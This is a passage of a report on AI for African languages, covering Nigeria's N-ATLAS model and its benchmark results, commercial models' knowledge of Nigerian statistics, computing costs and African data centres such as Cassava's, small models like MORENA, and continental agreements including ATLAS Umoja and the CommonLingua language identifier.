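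A larger uncertainty is whether Ajayi compared N-ATLAS with the right baseline. Awarri's page gives Llama 3 as the starting point, but it lists a context length of 131,072 tokens, which matches Meta's later Llama 3.1, whereas the original Llama 3 could handle only 8,192. A sample output on the page also gives the model's knowledge cutoff as December 2023, the same as Llama 3.1's. If Awarri did start from Llama 3.1, Ajayi compared N-ATLAS with an older model than the one it was built on, and Meta deserves part of the credit for the gains. Repeating the test with Llama 3.1 would settle this with little work.

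N-ATLAS also remains far better in English than in the other three languages. When given worked examples, its best averages were 72.1 in English, 54.6 in Hausa, 49.3 in Igbo and 47.9 in Yoruba. GPT-4.1, released several months earlier, averages 67.0 on AfroBench-LITE across 14 African languages. The two models' scores are only roughly comparable because they cover different languages and GPT-4.1's average may include translation, but they suggest that N-ATLAS was well behind the best commercial models when it was released.

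### Do commercial models know more about Nigeria?

A direct comparison with newer models appeared in November 2026. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, tested eight models on 100 questions about Nigeria's population and health, such as the number of children per woman. Native speakers at Obafemi Awolowo University wrote the questions in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Pidgin, then translated them into English. The answers came from official statistics. These are the percentages of correct answers:

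| Model | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 28 | 26 | 29 | 31 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 28 | 26 | 21 | 25 | 24 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 29 | 23 | 25 | 25 | 19 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 15 | 17 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters (Alibaba) | 18 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Mistral Large 3, 675 billion parameters | 17 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
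| N-ATLAS, 8 billion parameters | 15 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| AfroLlama-V1, 8 billion parameters | 11 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 5 |

The three American models got two to three times as many answers right as N-ATLAS in most of the languages. N-ATLAS did surprisingly well against the other models, given its size. Its average in the Nigerian languages equaled Qwen3's, which has almost 30 times as many parameters, and was higher than Mistral Large 3's. But with only 100 questions, a score near 10% could easily be six points higher or lower by chance.

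No model was accurate enough to answer citizens' questions about Nigerian statistics from memory. On the same questions about Britain and the United States, the three strongest models got 66% to 79% right in English. Letting models answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language made almost no difference. This means the models failed mostly because they lacked the facts, rather than because they were weak in Nigerian languages.

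Afolabi and colleagues suggest that the figures are hard to learn because they are in the tables of PDF reports, whereas models learn mainly from running text. A service could instead search the official tables when somebody asks a question and give the relevant page to the model. N-ATLAS would be a weak choice for that job too, because it requires reading comprehension, on which N-ATLAS scored 35.8% in Yoruba, 36.5% in Igbo and 43.7% in Hausa when given no examples.

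The test measures only recall of statistics, and the correct answers to 81 of the 100 Nigerian questions come from one survey report. Claude Opus 5 marked all the models' responses, including its own. Llama was not among the eight models, so the results can't show whether Awarri's fine-tuning added any knowledge of Nigeria. A test of how naturally each model writes Hausa could produce a different ranking, but nobody has published one that includes both N-ATLAS and the current commercial models.

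### GovGuide and the search for users

The most visible public service in these languages is GovGuide Nigeria, a chatbot that the communications ministry launched in May 2026. It answers questions about government services by text and voice in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. The Nigerian company Publica AI developed it with Meta and NCAIR. It does not appear to use N-ATLAS; TechCabal's *Nigeria launches Meta-backed AI chatbot for government information access* (2026) reports that it runs on Meta's Llama models.

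None of the partners mentioned N-ATLAS in the launch statements collected in Media Rights Agenda's *Communications Ministry, Meta Launch GovGuide Nigeria, an AI-Powered Government Services Chatbot*. Publica AI's chief executive, Ignatius Willie, credited Meta's open models and hundreds of Nigerian language contributors. The ministry had good reason to promote its own model at the launch, so its silence suggests it chose other software, though GovGuide may use one of the N-ATLAS speech recognisers without advertising it.

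GovGuide covers 35 ministries and more than 60 agencies, on the web and through WhatsApp (Ekpeke, 2026, *Mixed reactions as Nigeria launches “GovGuide”*). Early users reported that the site was sometimes down and that the chatbot answered some questions about local government with "I don't know". For an official service, that answer is better than an invented procedure. One commenter thought Google's Gemini did better. These are a few reactions from the first days, and the ministry has not published usage figures or error rates.

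There is little evidence of other use. Awarri aimed the release at developers, and Bilesanmi Faruk of the education company Lena told TechCabal in 2025 that Lena was building the Yoruba and Nigerian English recognisers into an offline app for children. This is a sensible use for small models where internet access is poor, although the terms of use list children's speech among the models' weaknesses. *From Speech to Text Corpora* (2026) describes using NCAIR's Hausa recogniser to transcribe online videos. The researchers chose it partly for its reported accuracy and partly because a national institution backed it.

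One copy of the language model's download page shows 259 downloads in the previous month and 18 small public applications that use the model. A single download can serve many people, so these figures do not measure how many people use it. That copy also shows that no hosting company offered the model as a ready-made online service, so each developer has to find a machine to run it on. In August 2026 the page still offered version 1.0 and listed longer inputs, less bias and more languages as future work.

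N-ATLAS may have influenced other governments more than it has Nigerian services. *GSMA and Five African Governments Launch ATLAS Umoja AI* (Whitehead, 2026) presents the continental alliance as an attempt to extend Nigeria's template.

### Should a state build its own model?

Awarri's main argument is control. Afariogun told TechCabal that foreign companies make fantastic technology but "don't prioritise us", and his colleague Itua Aizehi called the project a matter of sovereignty. A government that depends on a company's online service has to accept the company's prices and its decisions about which languages to support, and may have to send citizens' questions abroad. Nigeria has already been in conflict with one supplier, Meta, which its data protection regulator fined $32.8 million over alleged violations, including unauthorised transfers of data. Reports later indicated that the regulator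 waived the fine after a settlement.

This is a good reason to run a model on machines in Nigeria, but the model does not have to be Nigerian. A ministry could get the same protection by downloading Llama or another open-weights model, because a company can't remotely withdraw or change a copy already on the ministry's computers. N-ATLAS itself depends on foreign technology at nearly every step: Meta's model, OpenAI's speech recogniser, Google's and OpenAI's translations, and Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The project adds the ability to decide which languages and subjects to train for, which Nigeria has so far used mainly for its three largest languages.

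The cost argument for N-ATLAS is hard to assess while the budget is secret. An eight-billion-parameter model is fairly cheap to run, and Afolabi and colleagues ran N-ATLAS on a single GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. There is no fee per token, but somebody has to pay for the machine even when few people use it. Ajayi, who built a public demonstration of N-ATLAS, warned that it might be paused at times to save money. A commercial service charges only for what people use, which probably suits a small pilot better.

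A national project had the most to offer in speech. OpenAI's much larger Whisper large-v3 is close to useless in Yoruba and Hausa, so even a modest local recogniser could be a large improvement. But private companies have also entered this market. Intron's Sahara v2 added Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Pidgin because customers wanted them, according to TechCabal's *Nigerian AI startup Intron expands speech recognition platform to 57 languages*. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Intron's Sahara v2.5 Handles Mid-Sentence Language Switching* that Intron released a version in August 2026 that copes with speakers who switch between English and an African language in mid-sentence. The terms of N-ATLAS list this kind of switching as a limitation.

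The strongest argument against a national model is that commercial models improve quickly. Within about a year, Claude's best result in Yoruba on a knowledge test rose almost to its English level, while N-ATLAS stayed at its first version. Similarly, in Rwanda, GPT-4o did far better at translation than locally developed software. A government that wants to keep up would have to repeat the fine-tuning whenever a better open model appears, and pay for testing each time.

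Afariogun replies that Nigeria will fall further behind if it waits for its own data centres before building anything. Engineers do learn by training and releasing a model, and a country without such engineers would struggle to check what a foreign supplier delivers. Rwanda's shortage of people who can fine-tune a model shows that this is a real problem. But Nigeria could train engineers just as well by having them adapt and test existing models for particular services, and it would also get a working clinic line or benefits office.

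The recordings will probably stay useful for longer than the models. Awarri could use them to fine-tune each new generation of speech recognisers, whereas a language model based on Llama 3 becomes outdated as newer models are released. The Efik and Ibibio recordings are especially valuable because companies have much less reason to collect speech in those languages than in Hausa. If the ministry has the contributors' consent, it could publish the recordings under an open licence so that universities and companies can build the recognisers that N-ATLAS does not yet include.

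## Computing access: cloud credits, African data centres and what each kind of work needs

Awarri used Amazon's and Google's cloud services for N-ATLAS, a project meant to make Nigeria less dependent on foreign technology. Africa has about a fifth of the world's people but less than 1% of global data-centre capacity, according to The Rockefeller Foundation's *Cassava Technologies and Rockefeller Foundation Expand Access to Artificial Intelligence Computing* (2025). Funders have responded with cloud credits, and companies are building data centres on the continent. How much this helps depends on the kind of work, because pretraining a language model can take tens of thousands of times as much computing power as fine-tuning it.

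### What training and serving a model cost

A common rule of thumb gives the amount of arithmetic needed to train a language model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For every token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

N-ATLAS has eight billion parameters and about 392 million tokens of training data, so one pass through the data takes about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training runs at 40% of that speed, one chip completes the pass in 13 hours.

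The costs below assume a price of $3 an hour per chip, close to the $3.30 implied by estimates from Amini (2026), a company whose software reads scanned documents.

| Job | Operations | Hours on one H100 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on 392 million tokens | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 13 | $39 |
| Pretrain a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens | 9 × 10²¹ | 6,250 | $19,000 |
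| Pretrain an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ | 500,000 | $1.5 million |

These are minimum costs. The same formula gives about two hours on one H100 for training South Africa's MzansiLM, but the training took 27 hours on four university GPUs. Those GPUs may have been slower, and very small models tend to use a GPU's computing capacity inefficiently. Developers also have to repeat failed runs. Even so, 100 attempts at the N-ATLAS run would cost only about $3,900.

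A small grant can therefore easily pay for fine-tuning, and a larger one can pay for pretraining a small model. Neither can pay for the last job in the table. LINGUA Africa's suggested maximum of $400,000 in credits would cover about a quarter of it.

Training costs end when the model is finished, but a public service needs computing power for as long as people use it. If five million people each asked one question a week, the service would have to answer 260 million questions a year. That would cost about $1.1 million a year at $0.0044 per answer, the price researchers paid for answers in Kinyarwanda in the Rwandan health study.

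A ministry could also run an eight-billion-parameter model itself. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and chips are much less efficient at it than at training. If each question and answer came to 1,000 tokens and the chips achieved 5% of their top speed, the service would use fewer than three chips on average. But most people ask questions during the day, so the ministry might need eight chips, at about $210,000 a year. That is more than 5,000 times the cost of the fine-tuning run, and a one-off grant would eventually run out.

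### Cassava's data centre in Cape Town

The largest attempt to provide this kind of computing power in Africa comes from Cassava Technologies, a telecoms and data-centre group founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa. Its headquarters are in Britain, and its shareholders include Google and Nvidia.

In March 2025 Cassava agreed to put Nvidia's chips in its African data centres. The first were due to be running in South Africa by June, according to Nanyang Technological University's *Nvidia and Zimbabwean billionaire to boost African AI capacity* (2025). In November, Masiyiwa told a conference in Cape Town that the company had acquired 12,000 GPUs (Mzekandaba, *Cassava’s Cape-based AI factory makes headway*, 2025). The GPUs were to go to five sites across the continent.

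By May 2026, Ziaad Suleman, Cassava's head in South Africa, was calling 12,000 to 13,000 GPUs an "aspiration". He told ITWeb that the Cape Town site would open soon. The following month, the site ranked 36th on TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. The processor core count in its entry matches 248 servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each, or 1,984 GPUs.

*Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs* (Bannier, 2026) reported in November that Cassava's Cape Town site had more than 2,000 GPUs, about a sixth of the 12,000 announced a year earlier. The site opened roughly a year late. Cassava and Vodafone have also launched a site in Egypt where businesses and government bodies can rent GPUs (Whitehead, 2026, *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory*).

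The Cape Town machine is still large enough to pretrain the eight-billion-parameter model in the table. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so pretraining would take about 11 days on the whole machine. An African government could train such a model on the continent if it could pay for the computing time and find enough text.

However, it would have to wait for a place. Bannier reports that Cassava's data centres filled up sooner than the company expected, and that it now hopes to have 40,000 GPUs by 2030. The company is trying to raise up to $1 billion, mostly for chips, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026). That is over 50 times what donors have pledged to their African language initiative. The talks may not lead to a deal. If they do, investors will expect a return, so the new chips will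 mainly serve customers who can pay.

Smaller competitors are entering the market. *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work* (Moyo, 2026) reports that in August 2026 three companies announced a South African cloud service with more than 400 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. Competition could lower prices, which would help language projects even if none of these companies gave them a discount.

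### Who gets time on the machine

Cassava began renting out GPUs in 2025 but had not announced its prices by late that year, according to ITWeb Brainstorm. It still doesn't seem to publish an hourly price, so a university has to ask for a quote to compare Cassava's prices with a foreign cloud company's.

The company has signed several agreements to widen access. ITWeb's *Cassava Technologies, Zindi collaborate on AI services* (2025) reports one with Zindi, a network of African data scientists. Another would give more than 3,000 members of the South African AI Association access, according to Cassava Technologies (2025). But access may mean only the right to become a customer, and neither agreement is evidence that anyone has trained a model on the machine.

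In November 2025 the Rockefeller Foundation and Cassava promised computing time to several of the foundation's grantees. They include Digital Green, which advises farmers in Ethiopia and Kenya, Jacaranda Health, and Rising Academies, which uses technology to teach pupils in four African countries. All three work with people who need services in local languages. The partners did not say how many hours each organisation would get or who would pay for them.

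A new charity in Kigali, the AI Skills and Compute Africa Foundation (AISCA), plans to give away time on Cassava's chips. When it opened in May 2026, it aimed to make grants to 25,000 innovators and 10,000 researchers but set no deadline, according to Billionaires.Africa's *Billionaire Strive Masiyiwa's Cassava Technologies backs new African AI foundation* (2026). In July, its waiting list was still open and had 306 entries from 22 countries. AISCA planned to start with Kenya, South Africa, Nigeria and Rwanda.

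AISCA's targets are far too high for the present machine. If Cassava gave it all 1,984 chips for a year, each of the 35,000 recipients would get about 500 hours on one chip. That is plenty for fine-tuning, but the charity will get only a fraction of that time. The machine is also now full, so Cassava gives up a sale for every free hour it provides.

No government appears to subsidise African-language work on Cassava's machine. A government could buy a fixed share of the machine's time in advance and distribute it to universities and language projects. A 5% share would provide about 870,000 chip-hours a year for $2.6 million, at the price assumed above. The proposed Africa AI Fund could also do this.

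### What cloud credits can and can't do

Microsoft and Google can give cloud credits much faster than anyone can build a data centre, because their machines already exist. A research group that receives credits can usually start work within days and doesn't have to buy, cool or repair hardware. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, since list prices include a profit.

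Cloud credits help people with no computing budget the most. UNDP's *Only five percent of Africa’s AI talent has the compute power* reports that 95% of Zindi's users rely on ordinary laptops or on Colab, a free Google service with usage limits. Another 4% can pay for GPUs, mostly around $1,000 a month. Zindi runs data science competitions and has many users who are still learning, so these figures are weak evidence about funded language projects.

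The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) estimates that $1,000 a month buys two hours a day on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, or about $17 an hour. The South African start-up Vambo AI estimates the equivalent of less than $2 an hour for the same chip. UNDP may have counted a server with eight chips, since some cloud companies rent them that way. A researcher who needs only one chip may save money with a supplier that rents them singly.

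Credits usually expire and work only with the company that issued them. Suppose a Ugandan clinic builds a Luganda telephone service with two years of Microsoft credits. By the time the credits run out, the service stores its recordings on Microsoft's machines and uses Microsoft's software to handle calls. Moving to a cheaper supplier would mean copying the data, rewriting parts of the service and testing it again, so the clinic may stay and pay the full price. It can limit this risk by using open models and standard software from the start, and by checking early what the service would cost without credits.

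Google had no African zones for its own AI chips, called TPUs, in November 2026, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *Fastest cloud AI chips and zones are outside Africa* (2026), and the largest AI machines of the major cloud companies are in Europe, the United States and Asia. Location hardly matters for training on public text, which can run overnight in Finland, but it matters more for phone conversations, where every delay is noticeable, and for medical records that the law may not allow a clinic to send abroad.

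### Publicly owned machines

A public computing centre can give computing time to projects that have little commercial value, such as a speech recogniser for a small language. South Africa's national Centre for High Performance Computing provides supercomputing to researchers. The University of Cape Town is setting up a GPU facility for AI with British and Canadian support. The university's researchers will also study who manages to use it and how to share its time fairly, according to the university's *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative*.

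Britain's *AI open access call* is an example of what a well-funded public system can offer. A single project could apply for between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on the Isambard-AI supercomputer. The upper limit is nearly three times what the largest training job in the table needs. Applications closed on 17 July 2026 and projects could start on 24 August at the earliest, a wait of at least five weeks. The awards did not include cash.

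Public machines avoid the expiry and lock-in of credits, but governments have to keep paying for electricity, repairs and staff, and eventually for new chips. For a country with only a few language projects, renting time is probably cheaper than owning a machine that stands idle between them.

### The AI Hub for Sustainable Development

Italy used its G7 presidency to set up the AI Hub for Sustainable Development with UNDP. The hub's main offer of computing power was a programme from October 2025 to March 2026. UNDP's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Application* (2025) described places for 20 established ventures that needed computing time immediately and 100 at an earlier stage. Both groups were to receive cloud or GPU credits and technical advice.

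There seems to be no public account of how many computing hours the ventures received or what they built with them. The programme wasn't specifically for language technology. Shega's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme opens for African AI innovators* lists 14 eligible countries, including Kenya, Ethiopia and Senegal but not Nigeria, South Africa, Rwanda or Malawi. On this evidence, the hub has organised access to computing power but has not shown that this benefited African languages.

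*UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that UNDP signed another partnership in October 2026, this time with GSMA, the mobile operators' association. One of its aims is again to improve access to computing power. This partnership would be much easier to judge than the first programme if the partners published the computing hours delivered and the models trained.

### MORENA and other small models

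In September 2026, Vambo AI released MORENA, an open-weights model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained from scratch for English, French and 12 African languages. The African languages include Hausa, Yoruba, Kiswahili and isiZulu, as well as isiNdebele, which has hardly any text to train on.

Training MORENA took about 22,000 hours on A100 chips and cost an estimated $40,000, according to the Taiwanese news report *非洲本土AI模型MORENA問世 擊敗科技巨頭展現成本效益* (葉, 2026). That figure covers computing but not salaries or text collection. At the African Next Voices price, $40,000 would buy only about 164 hours of recorded speech.

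MORENA came first among 26 models tested on predicting text in African languages. The test measures bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to store each byte of text using the model's predictions, which is lower when the predictions are better. MORENA scored 1.408, so a program using it could compress the text to about 18% of its original size. Counting bytes instead of tokens makes the comparison fair between models that split words differently.

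The model beat a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, which needs about 11 times as much computation. In eight of the 12 languages, it also beat Lugha-Llama-8B, which other developers had adapted for African languages. Its tokeniser helps to keep costs down by splitting text in African languages into fewer tokens. For the same text, Gemma 3 produces 1.39 times as many tokens and Llama 3.2 produces 1.53 times as many.

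These results don't show that MORENA can answer a citizen's questions. A model can predict the next word in a Shona newspaper well and still answer questions about vaccination badly. The comparison included other models whose parameters are public, but not the best commercial ones. *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that Vambo AI recommends fine-tuning MORENA for a particular task.

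In the same article, co-founder Isheanesu Misi calls MORENA the largest open African model trained from scratch. That is doubtful, because Hugging Face's *Aura-2B* describes an earlier model with 1.8 billion parameters that covers 37 African languages. He is clearly right, though, that such a project doesn't need a billion-dollar budget.

It is less clear whether African data centres made MORENA possible. Vambo AI has an agreement to use Cassava's machines, according to ITWeb Africa's *Cassava Tech, Vambo accelerate African AI solutions*. But the training estimate is in A100 hours, and the Cape Town machine has H200s, so Vambo AI may have trained the model elsewhere.

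Small models are most useful where the internet is slow or expensive. Each parameter normally takes up 16 bits, so an eight-billion-parameter model needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, too much for most phones. Developers can use a technique called quantisation to store each parameter in four bits instead, with some loss of accuracy. MORENA would then fit into less than one gigabyte. Vambo AI already offers a version that runs on a laptop without a GPU or an internet connection.

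Other developers have used similar methods. *AfriNLLB* (2026) describes translation models for ten languages spoken in Africa, made smaller by quantisation and by removing less useful parts of a larger model. Tether, a cryptocurrency company, has released open translation models for 19 African languages that run offline on phones, according to Whitehead's *Tether Releases Open Offline Translation Models for 19 African Languages* (2026). Lelapa AI's *Africa’s First Multilingual Small Language Model (SLM) Gets Even Smaller* reports that one winning team in a competition run by the South African company trained a model with just 177 million parameters to imitate a larger one.

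Running a model on users' own phones also removes most of the recurring cost of a service, since the users supply the chips and the electricity. But the developer can't correct a mistake for everyone at once. If the health ministry changes its recommended malaria treatment, an offline model will keep giving the old advice on each phone until the user downloads an update.

### Are chips the main obstacle?

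African language projects probably run out of data before computing power. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) combined three large public text collections and found about 500 million tokens in Hausa, 350 million in isiZulu and 318 million in Igbo. One H100 GPU could train an eight-billion-parameter model on all the Hausa text in about 17 hours, for $50. The researchers had so little text that they repeated the Hausa three times and the other two languages four times.

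MORENA had the same problem. If its chips ran at 40% of their top speed, they could have processed about 1.1 trillion tokens, but the AfriqueLLM collections contain under 10 billion tokens in total for six of MORENA's 12 languages. Vambo AI must have repeated the African-language text many times, added a lot of English and French text, or run its chips far below 40% of their top speed.

Skilled people are also scarce. More than half of African businesses name finding people with AI skills as their biggest barrier, ahead of funding, according to Google's *A New Blueprint to empower Africa’s next generation of AI builders*. Google sells training and cloud services, so it isn't a neutral source, but Rwanda's shortage of engineers who can fine-tune a model is consistent with this finding. Employing one engineer for a year, at an assumed $30,000, costs as much as 10,000 chip-hours.

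Electricity limits large data centres more than it limits individual projects. *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions* (Tredger, 2026) reports that Cassava's Boyd Chislett said 40,000 GPUs would need over 100 megawatts. That is at least 2.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. The solar panels planned for the University of Cape Town's facility would generate 220 to 240 megawatt-hours a year, enough to run about ten such chips continuously. Power is hardly a concern for a project that fine-tunes a speech recogniser on one chip for a weekend.

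AISCA's chief executive, Isobel Acquah, disagrees. She argues that Africa has the talent and ideas but has often lacked access to computing power, along with data and support. Her organisation exists to distribute computing time, but her argument has some force. People learn to train models by running many experiments, and someone limited to a free online service can't do that. Part of the skills shortage may therefore result from the chip shortage. Cassava's machine also filled up quickly, which shows that there is real demand for computing, though not how much of it comes from language work.

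Pelonomi Moiloa, who runs Lelapa AI, considers computing power, funding and data all scarce. In ITU's *Solve the African language problem for inclusive AI development*, she recommends small models for specific tasks, which need less of each. Such models suit transcription and translation well, but an assistant that answers questions on any subject still needs a much larger model, which few African organisations could afford to train.

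More computing power can also help produce data. Amini's model turns scanned pages into text for about $0.22 per 1,000 pages and had the lowest average error rate of five open models tested in ten African languages. At that price, converting a million scanned pages of old newspapers and government records would cost $220. Scanning the paper, checking the text and getting permission to use it would cost far more. A funder with $50,000 to bring a new language into AI could therefore set aside a few thousand dollars for computing and spend nearly all the rest on people.

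## ATLAS Umoja and the African Union: agreements between governments

African governments have made several agreements to work together on AI. The African Union adopted a continental strategy in 2024, 52 countries signed a declaration in Kigali in 2025, and in July 2026 five governments launched ATLAS Umoja AI with four companies and the GSMA, the mobile operators' association. Such agreements could spread the cost of language technology over several budgets, but no government is yet known to have put money into a shared fund. The most useful product so far is a small program from the operators' side that identifies the language of a text.

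### Why governments might share the work

Many African languages are spoken in more than one country. People speak Chichewa in at least four countries, Yoruba in Nigeria and Benin, and Kiswahili across much of East Africa. If Nigeria paid about $49,000 for 200 hours of Yoruba speech and released the recordings, Benin could use them for free, though it might want to add some from its own speakers.

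But governments then have the same free-rider problem as companies, since each may wait for the other to pay. An agreement solves this only if it commits each side to pay for or deliver something.

Countries save less by sharing when they speak different languages, because recordings of Maasai are of little use in Namibia. They can still share engineers, recording apps, consent forms, licences and testing methods, as well as computing centres that none of them could afford alone.

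### The African Union's strategy

The African Union's Executive Council, made up of ministers from member states, adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra in July 2024. It recommends investment in language technology for "local and indigenous African languages", help with digitising low-resource languages, and policies that use AI to preserve them. It also encourages governments to share data across borders and create regional data pools, which would suit languages spoken in several countries.

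These are recommendations, and the passages on language don't specify any languages, amounts of data or sums of money. Language is not one of the strategy's 15 action areas. The main recommendations on it are in a section on gender equality, inclusion and diversity, so a government could work through all 15 areas without recording any speech.

The strategy is firmer on funding for AI in Africa, which it says should come mainly from African governments and companies. It describes the African private sector's contribution so far as insignificant. Masakhane's Hub, whose named funders are all foreign, shows how far language work is from that goal. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that studies economic policy, describes a phased plan for 2025 to 2030 with a midterm review in 2027. Reviewers could then ask each government how much it has spent on language data.

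### The Kigali declaration and its $60 billion fund

In April 2025, ministers and officials at a summit in Kigali signed a declaration promising computing centres, training, open datasets and a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. The text in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does not mention languages. Its closest commitment is to open datasets for health, farming, education and climate.

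Of the 54 African countries, only Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo are missing from the list of signatories. Both have tens of millions of Kiswahili speakers, so a regional programme for that language would need both countries.

The declaration states that the fund "will be established" with public, private and philanthropic money. In The New Times' *What the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence means*, Crystal Rugege, whose centre helped organise the summit, spoke more cautiously of ambitions to raise the $60 billion.

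Nine months later, none of the $60 billion was known to exist. News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) reported in January that the fund was still largely a plan, with no binding formula for contributions and no public timetable for raising the money. The structure of the council meant to oversee it was also unclear. A Moroccan official had found it somewhat reassuring that someone had at least estimated the fund's cost.

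The sum would be hard to raise. Divided equally among the 52 signatories, it comes to about $1.15 billion each. News Ghana notes that more than 20 African countries are in debt distress or at high risk of it. Private investors could pay a large share, but they would expect a return, which a speech dataset in a language with few speakers can't offer.

Recording 200 hours of speech in each of 2,000 languages would cost about $98 million, less than 0.2% of the $60 billion. A much smaller fund reserved for language data would therefore help this field more than a $60 billion fund that never opens.

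Regional funds may be easier to set up. According to iAfrica, the East African Community has adopted a declaration committing its members to a Regional AI Technologies Fund. Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo both belong to the community, so this fund would be a better fit for work on Kiswahili. The African Development Bank and UNDP have launched a $10 billion AI initiative that aims to create up to 40 million jobs by 2035. Neither the fund nor the initiative is specifically for language technology.

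### How many countries have an AI policy

The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* names 17 countries that had adopted a national AI strategy by April 2026, just under a third of the continent's countries. It also lists one of them, Lesotho, as still preparing one, so the correct number may be 16. The safety report by Azime and colleagues gives an earlier count of 12, made when Kenya's strategy was still a draft.

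Nobody seems to have counted how many of these countries pay for language work. The OECD describes two state-backed models, Nigeria's N-ATLAS and Egypt's Karnak, an Arabic model with open weights. Egyptian officials already use Karnak to process documents and support public services. But Arabic has far more training text than most African languages, so Egypt's experience is weak evidence of what Benin could do for Fon.

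Whether a country has an AI strategy is a poor guide to its spending on languages. South Africa has paid for language data since the early 2000s, yet the OECD lists it as still developing its AI strategy. Rwanda adopted an AI strategy in 2022, but Germany paid for much of its Kinyarwanda data.

Azime and colleagues treat a national AI policy as one sign that a country's languages are ready for AI. Of the 57 African languages in FLORES-200, a widely used translation test, 41 are spoken in at least one country with such a policy. This measure is generous because a government can have an AI policy and ignore most of its country's languages. Most of the native speakers and technologists the researchers surveyed in several countries did not know whether their country had an AI strategy, and respondents generally saw government support as minimal or unclear.

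### The mobile operators' coalition

ATLAS Umoja grew out of a project run by mobile operators. In October 2025 the GSMA announced a coalition with 14 other organisations to build African language models (GSMA (2025)). Six were operators: Airtel, Axian Telecom, Ethio Telecom, MTN, Orange and Vodacom. The others included Awarri (the company behind N-ATLAS), Cassava Technologies, Lelapa AI and Masakhane's Hub.

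A feasibility study led by the GSMA and its members had concluded that African-led language models were technically feasible and economically viable. The announcement gives no costs or expected revenue to support the claim of economic viability. It promises working groups on data, computing power, talent and policy, but no budget.

The project's terms of reference describe a 12-month pilot led by the operators, with demonstrations at the GSMA's trade shows (GSMA (2025)). Members were to drop projects that failed quickly and expand those that worked. The terms also call for research into "sustainable commercial models" but exclude the subject from the working groups' discussions. Competition law may be the reason, since rival companies must be careful about discussing prices with each other. Because of this exclusion, the people planning the models could not discuss together who would pay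 to keep them running.

### CommonLingua and why identifying the language comes first

The coalition's first product was CommonLingua, which the GSMA and the AI company Pleias released in April 2026. It identifies the language of a piece of text. It covers 334 languages, 61 of them African, according to TechAfrica News' *Pleias and GSMA Launch CommonLingua* (2026).

Developers usually collect training text from a crawl, a copy of a large part of the web. The pages often have no reliable language label, so software has to add one. Developers need these labels before they can remove bad text with filters made for each language, decide how much of each language to include, and train the model. A wrong label affects every later step.

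Even a small error rate can ruin a collection in a rare language. Suppose a crawl contains 10 million English pages and 1,000 in isiNdebele. The language-identification software finds 830 of the isiNdebele pages and wrongly labels one English page in 1,000 as isiNdebele. That adds 10,000 English pages, so 92% of the "isiNdebele" collection is English.

Researchers use a score called F1 to catch this problem:

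F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of pages labelled isiNdebele that really are isiNdebele, here 830 out of 10,830, or 7.7%. Recall is the share of all isiNdebele pages that the software found, here 83%. The F1 score is only 0.14, although the software labelled 99.9% of all pages correctly.

TechAfrica News reports that older language identification tools also often make the opposite mistake, labelling text in African languages as English or French. That text then ends up in a much larger English or French collection, and developers may conclude that the African language has hardly any text online. Estimates of how much African-language text is on the web, such as those for FineWeb2, therefore depend partly on how well the software recognises these languages.

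Large language models have also had trouble identifying African languages. In results compiled by Azime and colleagues, three models from 2024 and 2025 were correct 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 94% to 98% for languages of western, northern and southern Europe.

CommonLingua has an accuracy of 83% and an average F1 of 0.79 on the CommonLID test, more than ten percentage points better than the leading identification tools. These are the developers' own figures, and the announcement includes no separate score for the African languages. Results on a real crawl will probably be worse for small languages, because they make up a much smaller share of the web than of a typical test.

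The program is also small and cheap to run, with two million parameters and a file size of eight megabytes. On one GPU it can label up to 3,000 texts a second, so it could label FineWeb2's four billion documents in about 15 days, for roughly $1,100 at $3 an hour. It reads bytes, the basic units in which computers store text, so it needs no tokeniser and can handle Amharic's Ethiopic script in the same way as Latin letters.

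CommonLingua's training data includes material from WAXAL, Google's open dataset, so WAXAL has already helped people who did not pay for it. But CommonLingua's 61 languages are only about 3% of Africa's total. It can also only sort written text, so it will find almost nothing in a language like Joola, which people use in broadcasts but rarely write.

### What the ATLAS Umoja partners promised

The GSMA and the five governments announced ATLAS Umoja in Abuja on 24 July 2026, at a conference of the African Telecommunications Union. "Umoja" means "unity" in Swahili. The four companies are Awarri, Zindi, Pawa AI and Mozisha. In the launch statement, GSMA (2026), the partners promise to share "expertise, datasets and best practice", attract investment and expand African language AI across the continent. They say the alliance will add to national programmes rather than replace them.

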